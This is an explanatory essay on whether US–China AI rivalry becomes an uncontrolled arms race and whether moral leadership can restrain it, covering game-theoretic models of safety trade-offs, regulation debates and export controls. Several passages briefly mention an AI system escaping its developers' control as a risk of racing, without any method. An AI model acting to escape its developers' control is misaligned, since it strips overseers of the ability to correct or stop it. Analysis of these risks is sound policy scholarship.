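# Whether national AI rivalry leads to an uncontrolled arms race, and whether moral leadership by states can restrain it

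## What an arms race is and what the two questions ask

An arms race is a competition between states in which each side builds up its military strength because the other is doing the same. The best-known cases are the battleship race between Britain and Germany before 1914 and the nuclear build-up of the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. Since the mid-2010s, officials, researchers and journalists have applied the term to artificial intelligence (AI), especially to the competition between the United States and China to build the most capable AI systems and use them in their economies and armed forces.

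The first question is whether that competition will push safety and ethics aside until nobody can control the result. The second is whether a state that binds itself first, through a law, an ethics code or a renunciation, can change what the others do. Both answers depend on what kind of competition this is, and calling it a "race" obscures the differences between kinds.

### Arms races, markets and finishing lines

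Political scientists distinguish arms races from ordinary military modernisation. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) describes a test by Michael Wallace that looks at how fast defence budgets grow. Defence spending has historically grown by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grows by more than 10 percent, and sometimes by 20 or 25. By this test, a state that buys new technology at the usual pace is only modernising, even if it has a particular rival in mind. Other scholars define arms races differently, and a test based on defence budgets is awkward to apply to AI because most of the money comes from companies.

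Those companies are mostly in a commercial contest rather than an arms race. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* points out that profit drives AI development, that the leading companies are not building weapons, and that revenue and market share are the most reliable measures of who is ahead. States in an arms race fear that falling behind will lead to defeat, while a company that falls behind loses sales. The two contests are hard to separate in AI because a model that finds faults in a bank's software can also find them in an enemy's network.

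A race in the everyday sense has a finishing line and a winner, as the contest to land on the Moon did. An arms race continues for as long as each side answers the other, though a Lawfare article on the concept notes that readers tend to assume the metaphor implies a finishing line. The usual candidate for one in AI is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can stand in for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance, or beyond it artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would far exceed human ability. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that ASI would settle the contest only if it brought a sudden leap in military power and defeated nuclear deterrence. If capability grew gradually instead, other states could build their own systems and stay roughly level.

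The winner's advantage is how much better off the state that comes first would be than the state that comes second. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, measure it on a scale from 0, where coming second is no worse than coming first, to 1, where the winner takes everything. Much of the disagreement about AI rivalry is about how large this advantage is.

### The security dilemma

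Two states can end up in an arms race even if neither wants anything the other has. John Herz named this mechanism the security dilemma in 1950. In Robert Jervis's standard 1978 formulation, many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. The second state cannot be sure what the first state's new weapons are for, so it arms too, which seems to the first to confirm its fears. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a later reassessment of Jervis's article, stresses that this spiral can lead to war even between states with compatible aims.

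Jervis thought the dilemma was worst when nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones and attack is easier than defence. AI meets the first condition. Katzke and Futerman describe the military and civilian uses of general-purpose AI as nearly indistinguishable, and a data centre full of advanced chips looks much the same from outside whichever use it serves. Rivals also cannot count AI as they count aircraft or missiles. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists this among the ways two governments could misjudge the balance between them.

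Whether AI favours attack is much less certain. Some analysts in the survey by Rendall and colleagues fear that AI could help an attacker find the submarines and mobile launchers that nuclear deterrence depends on, or design new biological weapons. The political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat such schemes. Even if he is right, the fear could matter, because a government that believes its deterrent is about to fail may act in a crisis before it finds out whether that belief is true.

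### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, offers two simple pictures of such a rivalry, which look alike but lead to very different advice. Both come from a model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the American research organisation RAND.

In the model, two countries each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated pace that neglects risk reduction. The country that builds AGI first gets a payoff *A*, and the other gets a smaller payoff *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which stands for the expected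 harm from an uncontrolled system, from misuse, or from war between great powers.

In this example, first place is worth 12, second place is worth 4, and the slower country has a one-in-four chance of finishing first. In the first case, the expected harm is small, with *c* = 1. The first number in each cell is Country 1's payoff.

| Prisoner's dilemma (*c* = 1) | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
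|---|---|---|
| Country 1 holds back | 8, 8 | 5, 9 |
| Country 1 races | 9, 5 | 7, 7 |

Country 1 does better by racing whatever Country 2 does. It gets 9 instead of 8 if Country 2 holds back, and 7 instead of 5 if Country 2 races. Country 2 faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 7 each, although both would get 8 if neither raced.

Now raise *c* to 4 and leave everything else alone.

| Trust dilemma (*c* = 4) | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
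|---|---|---|
| Country 1 holds back | 8, 8 | 2, 6 |
| Country 1 races | 6, 2 | 4, 4 |

Racing against a restrained rival is no longer the better choice, since it brings 6 and restraint brings 8. But if Country 2 races, Country 1 does better by racing too, getting 4 instead of 2. Each country wants to do whatever the other does, and both would rather hold back together. Game theorists also call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if every man stays at his post, but who each run off after a hare once they suspect the others will.

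The game changes from one type to the other when *c* equals (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). This is how much a country expects to gain by accelerating alone. It multiplies the increase in the country's chance of coming first by the difference in value between first and second place. With the numbers above, it is 0.25 × 8, or 2.

The difference affects what an agreement needs in order to work. In the prisoner's dilemma, a government has reason to break an agreement even when it is certain that the other side will comply, so the agreement needs enforcement through a penalty heavy enough to change the payoffs. (A penalty of 1.5 on any country that races would turn the first table into a trust dilemma.) In the trust dilemma, nobody gains by cheating on a partner who complies. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that a treaty would therefore not strictly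 need enforcement. The hard part would be assuring each side that the other will comply. Katzke and Futerman look to verification for that assurance, meaning ways for one party to check that another is keeping an agreement.

Repetition can make the prisoner's dilemma less severe. If two countries face the same choice repeatedly with no known last round, the threat that the other will race later may keep each restrained now. Abraham and colleagues show that this helps less with AGI than with tanks because the arrival of AGI ends the game. As another round becomes less likely, the threat of future punishment deters less.

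Mathematics cannot determine which table describes Washington and Beijing, because the entries are beliefs about a technology that nobody has built. In the RAND model, both countries also hold the same beliefs, which is a large assumption. If one government thinks the expected harm is 1 and the other thinks it is 4, the first races whatever the other does, and the second, knowing this, races too, even though it dreads the race.

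### What "uncontrolled" and "moral leadership" mean

An arms race is uncontrolled when the rivals would both prefer certain limits to none but cannot agree on them or keep to them. Two states can arm quickly without the race being uncontrolled, as long as they respect limits. The term also does not apply when both governments know the dangers and would still rather race than stop, even if that is unwise. The uncontrolled case is the bottom right-hand cell of either table, where both countries are stuck with an outcome worse for each than mutual restraint.

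Loss of control is different from an arms race. It means that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop it. A single laboratory with no rivals could lose control of a system, and two states could race for decades without doing so. The worry that connects the two is that racing governments and companies will skip the work that keeps systems controllable. Rendall and colleagues treat loss of control as the new danger in AI rivalry. Earlier arms races also carried the risks of being overtaken by a rival and stumbling into war, but a battleship could not escape the control of the navy that built it.

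A state shows moral leadership, the subject of the second question, when it accepts an ethical limit at a sacrifice to itself before its rivals do, partly so that they will follow. Much of what governments call leadership does not meet this definition. A state that renounces a weapon it could not have built gives up nothing. A state that signs a treaty on the same day as its rivals is bargaining rather than leading, though bargaining may be the better course. A state that keeps its restraint secret cannot influence anyone abroad by it, however much it gives up.

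The payoff tables show why such an example might or might not work. Suppose Country 1 visibly holds back before Country 2 has chosen. In the trust dilemma, Country 2 now has the assurance it lacked and does best by holding back too. In the prisoner's dilemma, Country 2 gets 8 if it holds back and 9 if it races, so it races. An example can succeed there only if it changes what Country 2 wants, for instance because its officials or voters come to see racing as shameful. A shared expectation of this kind about how states ought to behave is called a norm.

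Words alone are a weak first move. Katzke and Futerman class a public pledge to cooperate as a relatively weak commitment device. A government that breaks its pledge loses credibility, but they doubt that any realistic commitment could outweigh a state's fear for its survival. This is also why the definition of moral leadership requires a state to accept some loss, since a rival learns more from a limit that hurts the state adopting it than from a speech.

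### How "AI arms race" became a common phrase

People who wanted to prevent an AI arms race did much to spread the term. In 2015, prominent AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The signatories wrote that "a global arms race is virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushes ahead with these weapons.

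Two events in 2017 led people to apply the phrase "arms race" to AI in general. In July China's government published a national plan to make the country the world's leading centre of AI by 2030, with an industry worth about $150 billion. The plan was largely industrial policy, but many in Washington read it as a challenge. In September Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. By 2021, according to Scharre, "AI arms race" was a catchphrase among both critics and supporters of military AI.

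American official bodies then took up the theme. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, led by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, warned of China's progress and asked for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended trying to reach AGI first through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. By September 2026 President Trump was declaring "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The name stayed the same over these eleven years, but the object of the race changed from a class of weapons to the whole technology.

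### Who is competing

As of late 2026, the United States and China lead in AI. Other states compete in narrower areas. Russia, Ukraine, Turkey and Iran compete in drones and other battlefield uses, while the European Union competes more by writing rules than by building frontier systems. How hard China's government is trying to reach superintelligence is disputed. Rendall and colleagues, for example, do not think it is determined to do so yet.

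Private companies build most of the leading AI systems. The main frontier developers, the companies that make the most capable general models, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. Some openly say they are aiming for superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues cite Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who announced a roadmap towards it backed by more than $53 billion. Governments fund these companies, buy from them and regulate them, and also control exports of advanced chips. China's armed forces buy much of their AI equipment from young private firms.

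RAND's analysts have stressed that several races overlap, among states, among firms and among researchers. The two-country tables leave this out because they are based on the assumption that a government sets the pace for its companies. American developers race one another as well as China, and would still have reasons to hurry if China stopped. A government's ethical limit on its own army does not bind the firms on its territory, and in a democracy the next administration may drop the limit.

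### Five positions

There are five main positions in the debate. The first is that rivalry between states, and between the companies they protect, leads them to neglect safety and ethics, because whoever slows down to take care falls behind. The second accepts much of this danger but holds that the race must be won, because an authoritarian rival with a decisive advantage in AI would be worse than the risks of moving fast. The third is that "arms race" is the wrong term, because the competition is mostly commercial and has no clear finish line, and that using the term may help start such a race. The fourth is that self-interest alone can restrain rival states once each fears loss of control more than it fears coming second. The fifth is that one state's moral example can restrain others by showing that a limit is possible and by making violations damage a government's reputation.

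## The argument that rivalry between states pushes safety and ethics aside

Rivalry can make governments and companies careless even when all of them would like to be careful. A developer that tests a system for dangerous behaviour, fixes what it finds and delays the release until the fixes work is using time, staff and computing power that could have made the system more capable. This would hardly matter if nobody minded who came first, but the larger the winner's advantage, the more a developer stands to lose from each month of delay.

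An AI accident can harm countries that had no part in building the system, for example if the system escapes its developer's control or starts a war by wrongly reporting an incoming attack. The state that took the risk suffers only part of the harm, but keeps the gains if no accident happens. It therefore accepts more danger than it would if it suffered all the harm itself.

Its rival makes the same calculation. If both drop a month of testing, neither gains on the other and both systems are less safe. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, except that each side chooses how cautious to be instead of choosing between two speeds.

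The physicists who built the first atomic bomb faced an extreme trade-off between safety and speed. In 1942 Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations made this look very unlikely, but some worry lasted until the first test in 1945. The project continued anyway, partly for fear of a German bomb. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) use the episode to illustrate the trade-off in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They add in a note that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany's defeat had become obvious.

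### The model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned this reasoning into a small mathematical model, which later researchers have extended. In the model, several teams, which could be companies or countries, compete to build the first powerful AI.

Each team starts with a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ. The team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winning team's safety level is *s*, its AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

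A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that enmity can be high because the two states are old enemies or, even without hatred, because the technology would give the winner a great deal of power. Even bitter enemies have little reason to cut corners to build a slightly better tank, because it would give the winner little extra power.

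The ceiling µ measures how much capability counts compared with recklessness. When µ is large, teams differ so much in capability that skimping on safety seldom changes who wins. When µ is close to zero, skimping determines the winner, and every team ends up taking no precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues predict what the teams will do by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. They imagine the teams reaching it gradually, as one team cuts back slightly on safety, the others respond by doing the same, and this continues until no team would gain by cutting further.

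### Two teams that know each other's strength

The simplest case has two teams that know each other's capability. The leader is ahead by *D* and has chosen safety level *s*.

If the laggard lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability *s* and the laggard then gets 1 − *e*, so the laggard's expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). To overtake, the laggard must make up the gap by setting its own safety just below *s* − *D*. It then wins, and its expected payoff is *s* − *D*, the probability that its AI works. The laggard does better by overtaking when *s* − *D* is larger than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

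The leader therefore cannot raise its safety level above *D*/*e* without the laggard undercutting it. Armstrong and colleagues give this rule for the winner's safety when capabilities are public, with complete safety as the upper limit. Emery-Xu and colleagues get the same rule from their more general model when they remove luck from it.

| Lead *D* | Enmity *e* | Safety the leader can afford | Chance of disaster |
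|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80 percent |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50 percent |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60 percent |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 percent |

In the second row, competition halves both sides' expected payoffs. The leader gets 0.5 and the laggard 0.3. If both had taken complete precautions, the leader would still have won, and they would have received 1 and 0.6.

The first row is worse than its disaster figure alone indicates, because at *e* = 1 the laggard gets nothing whether the leader's AI works or destroys them both. The laggard therefore has no reason to agree to any safety pact, which would only make its rival's victory more likely to last. An agreement can help both sides only if each would rather see the other succeed than see everyone fail.

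### More teams, more enmity, more knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues compare three conditions. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, even its own. In the second, each team knows only its own. In the third, every team knows every team's capability. Putting numbers into their formulas gives the following chances of disaster.

| Conditions | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
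|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0 percent | 33 percent | 42 percent |
| Five teams, µ = 2, *e* = 1 | 60 percent | 67 percent | 67 percent |
| Two teams, µ = 1, *e* = 1 | 50 percent | 67 percent | 67 percent |
| Two teams, µ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0 percent | 56 percent | 42 percent |

Going from two teams to five makes disaster more likely in every column of the table. Lowering enmity makes it less likely. However, extra teams can reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. Only weak teams take risks under those conditions, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

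A team that knows nothing about capabilities can only weigh the average effects of a small cut in safety. A cut of ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/µ. The cut also makes the team's own AI more dangerous in the one case in *n* where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when the safety level *s* is µ/(*en*). For two teams with µ = 2 and *e* = 1, *s* is 1, so both take complete precautions.

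Once the teams know one another's capabilities, the average no longer matters, and danger arises whenever the top two are close. A team with a rival just behind it knows that a small cut in safety may decide the race, and so does the rival. If teams know only their own capability, danger arises when the winner is weak. This can happen only if every team is weak, which is rarer when capabilities vary widely. In the bottom row of the table, where enmity and µ are both low, public knowledge is instead safer than private knowledge.

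Secrecy may be safer while the race lasts, but it makes it harder to build the trust that could end the race. It also conflicts with arms control, because inspections show each side what the other has. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty.

### Laggards who gamble

Under the *D*/*e* rule, a tie is the worst case, because a leader with no lead takes no safety precautions. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), finds that a tie can be safer than a gap, because its model lets states wait.

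In their model, two states move up through three levels of knowledge about a risky technology over time. At each turn a state can hold off, use the most powerful version it can build, or, once it has reached the second level, use a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version is more likely to win the competition and more likely to cause a disaster. A state at the third level has mastered the technology and can no longer cause an accident. Losing the competition lowers a state's payoff by *e*, and a disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, which is always more.

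A laggard at the lowest level has only a crude version of the technology, which is dangerous to use. If it catches up, it can get the same power from a version it understands better. When its enmity towards the leader is high and the crude version is effective, the laggard uses that version at once despite the risk, so the danger falls if it draws level. When enmity is moderate, or the crude version would probably fail, the laggard is willing to take risks only after catching up, so the situation is safer while it is behind. If enmity is low enough, neither state uses the technology until it is safe. Stafford and colleagues prove this pattern for technologies whose weaker version is nearly safe and whose most powerful version is moderately dangerous, and they find it more widely in numerical tests.

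Stafford and colleagues compare the laggard to a runner in a race. A runner who is far behind gives up, and one who is level with the leader can hope to win fairly. The runner tempted to cheat is the one who can win only by cutting a corner. Holding a rival back in AI therefore makes the world safer only if the rival ends up too far behind to be tempted to neglect safety. A policy that slows a capable and hostile rival without stopping it could increase the risk. Stafford and colleagues warn against reading their results as advice to manage gaps between great powers, and think reducing enmity may work better. In their model, more enmity never lowers the risk.

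They also find that making a technology safer can make a disaster more likely. In one numerical example, with enmity set at 0.3, if the most powerful version has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster each time a state uses it, both states can settle into waiting while one is ahead and using only the weaker version if they draw level. If the chance is below about 17 percent, both use the most powerful version at every stage. Reducing the chance from just above 20 percent to just below 17 would therefore raise the overall danger. Economists call this risk compensation, as when drivers go faster because their cars have better brakes. Further improvements reduce the danger, because states that already use the most powerful version at every stage cannot become less cautious.

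Rendall and colleagues want states to share solutions to the alignment problem, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, because no state gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligence. As a precedent, they cite the United States telling the Soviet Union during the Cold War about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The results of Stafford and colleagues support such sharing between bitter rivals, who would take the risk anyway, and support sharing any solution that removes most of the danger. Sharing a partial solution between cautious states is more doubtful, because it may lead them to deploy a system they had been right to hold back.

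### Luck and secrecy

In the Armstrong model, the highest score always wins. Real research involves luck, which Emery-Xu and colleagues add through a quantity they call decisiveness, *m*. A state whose performance is ahead of the other's by *L* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*mL*)). A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning when *m* is 1, 73 percent when *m* is 5 and 88 percent when *m* is 10.

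When decisiveness is low, giving up some safety barely improves a state's chance of winning, so the state has little reason to do it. Under most conditions they examine, the risk of disaster rises with decisiveness. They expect decisiveness to be low early in a field's history, when nobody knows which approach will work, and higher once the remaining steps are clear. In 1939 and 1940, for example, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing their results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the American government could forecast when it would have a bomb, and it spent heavily to build one.

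Luck also changes the finding about information. States that learn where they stand may discover that they are far apart, in which case the laggard stops competing and the leader can afford to be careful. Or they may discover that they are close, and cut corners. In the main numerical example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, the calming effect is stronger until *m* reaches about 6, and above that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge. The warning from Armstrong and colleagues therefore applies best to the last stage of a decisive race between bitter rivals. It is a poor general argument for secrecy in AI. (States that know nothing even about their own capability are never worse off in either model, but no government can choose that condition.)

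Secrecy can be dangerous because a state may wrongly believe that it is behind. In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds. The United States responded with a rapid build-up. In 1961 it learned that it had about 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that reliable information might have prevented the build-up. The case only loosely supports their model, because it shows a state buying more weapons rather than taking fewer precautions with each one.

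A government that believes a small lead in AI will be decisive also has a reason to cut corners on safety, even if it is wrong. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded excitement about rapid progress could make a race riskier. They also show that if autocracies care less about disasters, a democracy takes fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy. They assume that autocracies care less, by analogy with research on how democracies treat casualties in war.

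One of the extensions by Emery-Xu and colleagues probably suits AI better than the original model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which only the winner can cause a disaster. An AI system could also escape while a losing developer is testing it. When either side can cause a disaster, each state's own precautions protect it less, so both states take fewer. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this effect raises the risk whatever the states know about each other.

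### From safety to ethics and law

The restraint in these models can be an ethical limit as well as a safety test. A ban on using personal data without consent can slow a developer down, and a rule that a human must approve each strike can slow a weapon. If *s* stands for how far a state keeps such limits, much the same pressure applies to them. Ethical limits are in one respect more vulnerable to it, because every racer in the models has a selfish reason to take some safety precautions, since a disaster hurts it too. A government that uses AI to keep watch on a minority may not suffer at all, in which case it has no selfish reason to restrain itself.

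A government can stop this kind of competition within its own country by imposing the same rule on every company. Rendall and colleagues point out that this is much harder between states, which have no government above them. They also think that racing leaves less time, money and staff for work on alignment. In their view, it makes Washington and Beijing less able to cooperate on safety research and encourages secrecy, which deprives the public of a proper debate about the risks.

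Rendall and colleagues add a problem that would remain even if most developers were careful. Developers will disagree about what is safe, and the one most optimistic about safety will go ahead first, which researchers call the unilateralist's curse. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 projects in 37 countries aiming at AGI, some of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those projects were likely to reach the frontier, so the number exaggerates the danger, but a small group of leading developers can have the same problem.

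Fear of the rival may also lead governments to take more risk than the models allow for. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. The three compare this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Someone who means that slogan would prefer a disaster to a rival's success, which the models represent as an enmity above 1. Armstrong and colleagues mention this possibility but leave it out of their analysis.

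In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country should weaken its oversight of AI now, secure a lead, and write the rules later from a position of strength. He finds this belief in American politics from 2022 onwards. Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it without "European-style regulations". In 2025 President Trump cancelled his predecessor's executive order on AI, describing its safeguards as a threat to American technological leadership. Congress considered but did not pass a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which supporters defended as necessary to avoid losing to China. OpenAI and Google also cited national security when they asked Washington for relief from state regulation.

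Abiri sees a narrower version of this in China. Draft rules on generative AI would have required companies to get a licence in advance. The final rules of July 2023 dropped that requirement but kept the security assessments and the demand that content uphold "core socialist values". Competition seems to have weakened the rules that slowed companies but not the ones that protect the Communist Party. Abiri concedes that the Chinese evidence is more circumstantial, because officials there deliberate in private. He thinks the same motive turns proposals between states into vague promises. In his reading, the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU endorsed at a British summit in 2023, bound them only to meet again.

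These examples show politicians and companies giving rivalry as their reason, but they are weaker evidence that rivalry was the cause. A company that dislikes regulation will use whatever argument works, and Abiri says that the Regulation Sacrifice survives because it serves powerful interests. Without China, some of the same people would have opposed the same laws on grounds of cost. Rivalry gives them an argument that is hard to answer, because anyone who defends a safeguard can be accused of helping an enemy.

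Abiri's main claim is that the bargain fails by its own standards. It makes sense only if a lead lasts, if rules slow companies down substantially, and if being first brings more security than hasty deployment takes away. On the first point, he cites results from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of competing systems. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, even though American AI companies attracted $109 billion in private investment in 2024 and Chinese companies only $9.3 billion.

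A small gap in the quality of chat answers does not prove that a military lead would also be brief. Abiri accepts that giving up safeguards could be rational if even a one-year lead brought decisive benefits. The disagreement therefore depends on how large the winner's advantage would be, which website rankings cannot measure.

### Whether caution really costs a lead

Abiri also argues that well-designed rules often speed up innovation, and says that companies report smoother development under clear governance. If he is right, the argument that rivalry leads to recklessness fails at its first step, because caution does little to slow development. Rivalry could still do harm, but only if governments gave up safeguards in the mistaken belief that this would speed them up.

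A related objection is that unsafe systems are often useless to their owners. A general has no use for a drone swarm that attacks his own side, and a government that loses control of a superintelligence has not won anything. The models already include part of this, since a state gets nothing, or loses heavily, if its own system causes a disaster. States in the models still cut corners, because a risky chance of winning can be better than a safe defeat. Stafford and colleagues also examine a version in which an accident harms mainly the state responsible, and their main results still hold. They mention that aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people during the Second World War, while the armed forces were rapidly adopting new aircraft. The armed forces continued adopting them even though the accidents hurt the United States far more than its enemies.

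The objection is stronger when a system must be safe to perform well. This is true of much reliability work, since a model that follows instructions accurately is both safer and more useful. Stafford and colleagues accept in a footnote that the most competitive design may also be the safest in some respects. They claim only that serious trade-offs are common enough to be worth studying.

Suppose that, in the worked example, each unit of safety reduces performance by only a fifth as much as before, while the game, the players and their hostility stay the same. The laggard must now cut its safety five times as far to make up the same gap, so a lead of 0.2 protects the leader as well as a lead of 1 did. The leader can then choose complete safety even when *e* = 1, and the chance of disaster falls from 80 percent to zero.

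Buyers may also reward safety. A bank will pay more for a model that does not leak its records, and competition for such customers encourages companies to be careful. But buyers pay to prevent failures that would hurt them and that they can detect. They have much less reason to pay for safeguards against a model that helps a stranger make a biological weapon, or one that behaves well in every test but badly years later. The argument about rivalry is therefore weak for everyday reliability and strongest for rare, catastrophic failures, whose victims are mostly not customers.

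All three models assume the trade-off that they are often cited to support. Armstrong and colleagues define a team's score as its capability minus its safety, as do Emery-Xu and colleagues. Stafford and colleagues assume that a more powerful version of a technology is also more dangerous until a state has mastered it. Given these assumptions, it is unsurprising that competition reduces safety in the models. They are more useful for identifying when it does so severely, and suggest, for instance, that a capable laggard may be more dangerous than an equal. None of the three includes agreements between rivals, although *The IAEA Solution*, another GovAI model, finds that a leader and a laggard can sometimes keep a pact without outside enforcement.

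Researchers cannot learn from this mathematics how much performance a frontier developer gives up for a given amount of safety, or how people respond when they have to choose. To find out, they have to observe companies under competition, or put people into an artificial race and record what they do, as a behavioural experiment did in 2026.

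## The argument that the race must be won

Many people who accept that racing makes AI more dangerous still want their own country to race and win. They argue that if the United States stopped, China would carry on, so the danger would remain and China would lead. They expect the leader to largely decide how the world uses the technology, and they want that leader to be a democracy. They also argue that a country with a large enough lead can slow down before the most dangerous stage and use the time to work on safety.

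### The case for a democratic lead

The best-known version of this argument is in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. He proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority, and would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the contest than facing a stronger opponent. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and democracies had the upper hand.

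He saw no strong reason to think that AI by itself would favour democracy, because it is so useful for propaganda and surveillance. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, adds that authoritarian governments have always needed many people to watch and punish the rest, and that AI could replace them. The company points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies have used facial recognition and biometric data to repress people on a scale human officers alone could not manage.

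Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the argument more urgent in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay of June 2024. He predicted that AGI could arrive by 2027 and wrote that "the free world's very survival" was at stake (Kannegieter, 2024). He also argued that a lead of one or two years would give a country a reasonable margin to get safety right, unlike a lead of one or two months.

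The American government aims to win the AI race. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 had "Winning the Race" in its title and called victory imperative for the United States and its allies, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note in *Against racing to AGI*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent repeated the aim on 20 November 2026, after President Trump met China's leader Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. He called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

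### Beijing's answer

China's government rejects both the attempt to hold it back and the call to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei urged the AI industry to slow down and asked Washington to sell China no powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment and to crack down on smuggling. China's commerce ministry replied within two days, and Stan (2026) summarizes the reply in the headline *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Chinese authorities also called the essay "fearmongering" and accused American laboratories of "malicious competition", according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026). The *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, described the essay as an attempt to preserve American dominance and shut China out of global AI governance, as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally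 Discovered the Hardest Test*.

These objections have some force. If both countries slow down equally, the leader stays ahead, and if only one can buy the best chips, the gap is likely to widen. The entente strategy succeeds when China gives up competing, but Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not agree to a deal that puts it permanently in second place. A security dilemma can begin when a lead that Americans regard as a safety margin looks to China like a plan to keep it permanently weak.

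Beijing treats AI as potentially harmful. It regulates algorithms and training data and requires labels on AI-generated content. It has also expressed concern that someone could use Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software, as a weapon against Chinese interests. But it has not agreed to slow AI development on American terms.

Trump rejected the slowdown too, calling the executives' appeals for regulation a "hoax". Supporters of racing in each country can now cite the other government's refusal as proof that it will not stop. Neither refusal shows how the two governments would respond to an offer of equal terms, which matters a great deal if each is racing mainly out of fear.

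### Export controls

Frontier models need enormous numbers of specialised chips, and companies in the United States and allied countries make the best ones. In an essay of January 2026, which SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes, Amodei wrote that China was several years behind in producing such chips in quantity. He thought the critical period for building powerful AI would very likely fall within those years. On this reasoning, export controls only need to hold China back until the leading country has built the systems that matter most.

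The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later it extended the controls to less capable chips and to more countries through which Chinese buyers could obtain them, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). In January 2025 the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The rule also covered the weights of some closed models, according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief would need them to copy the model.

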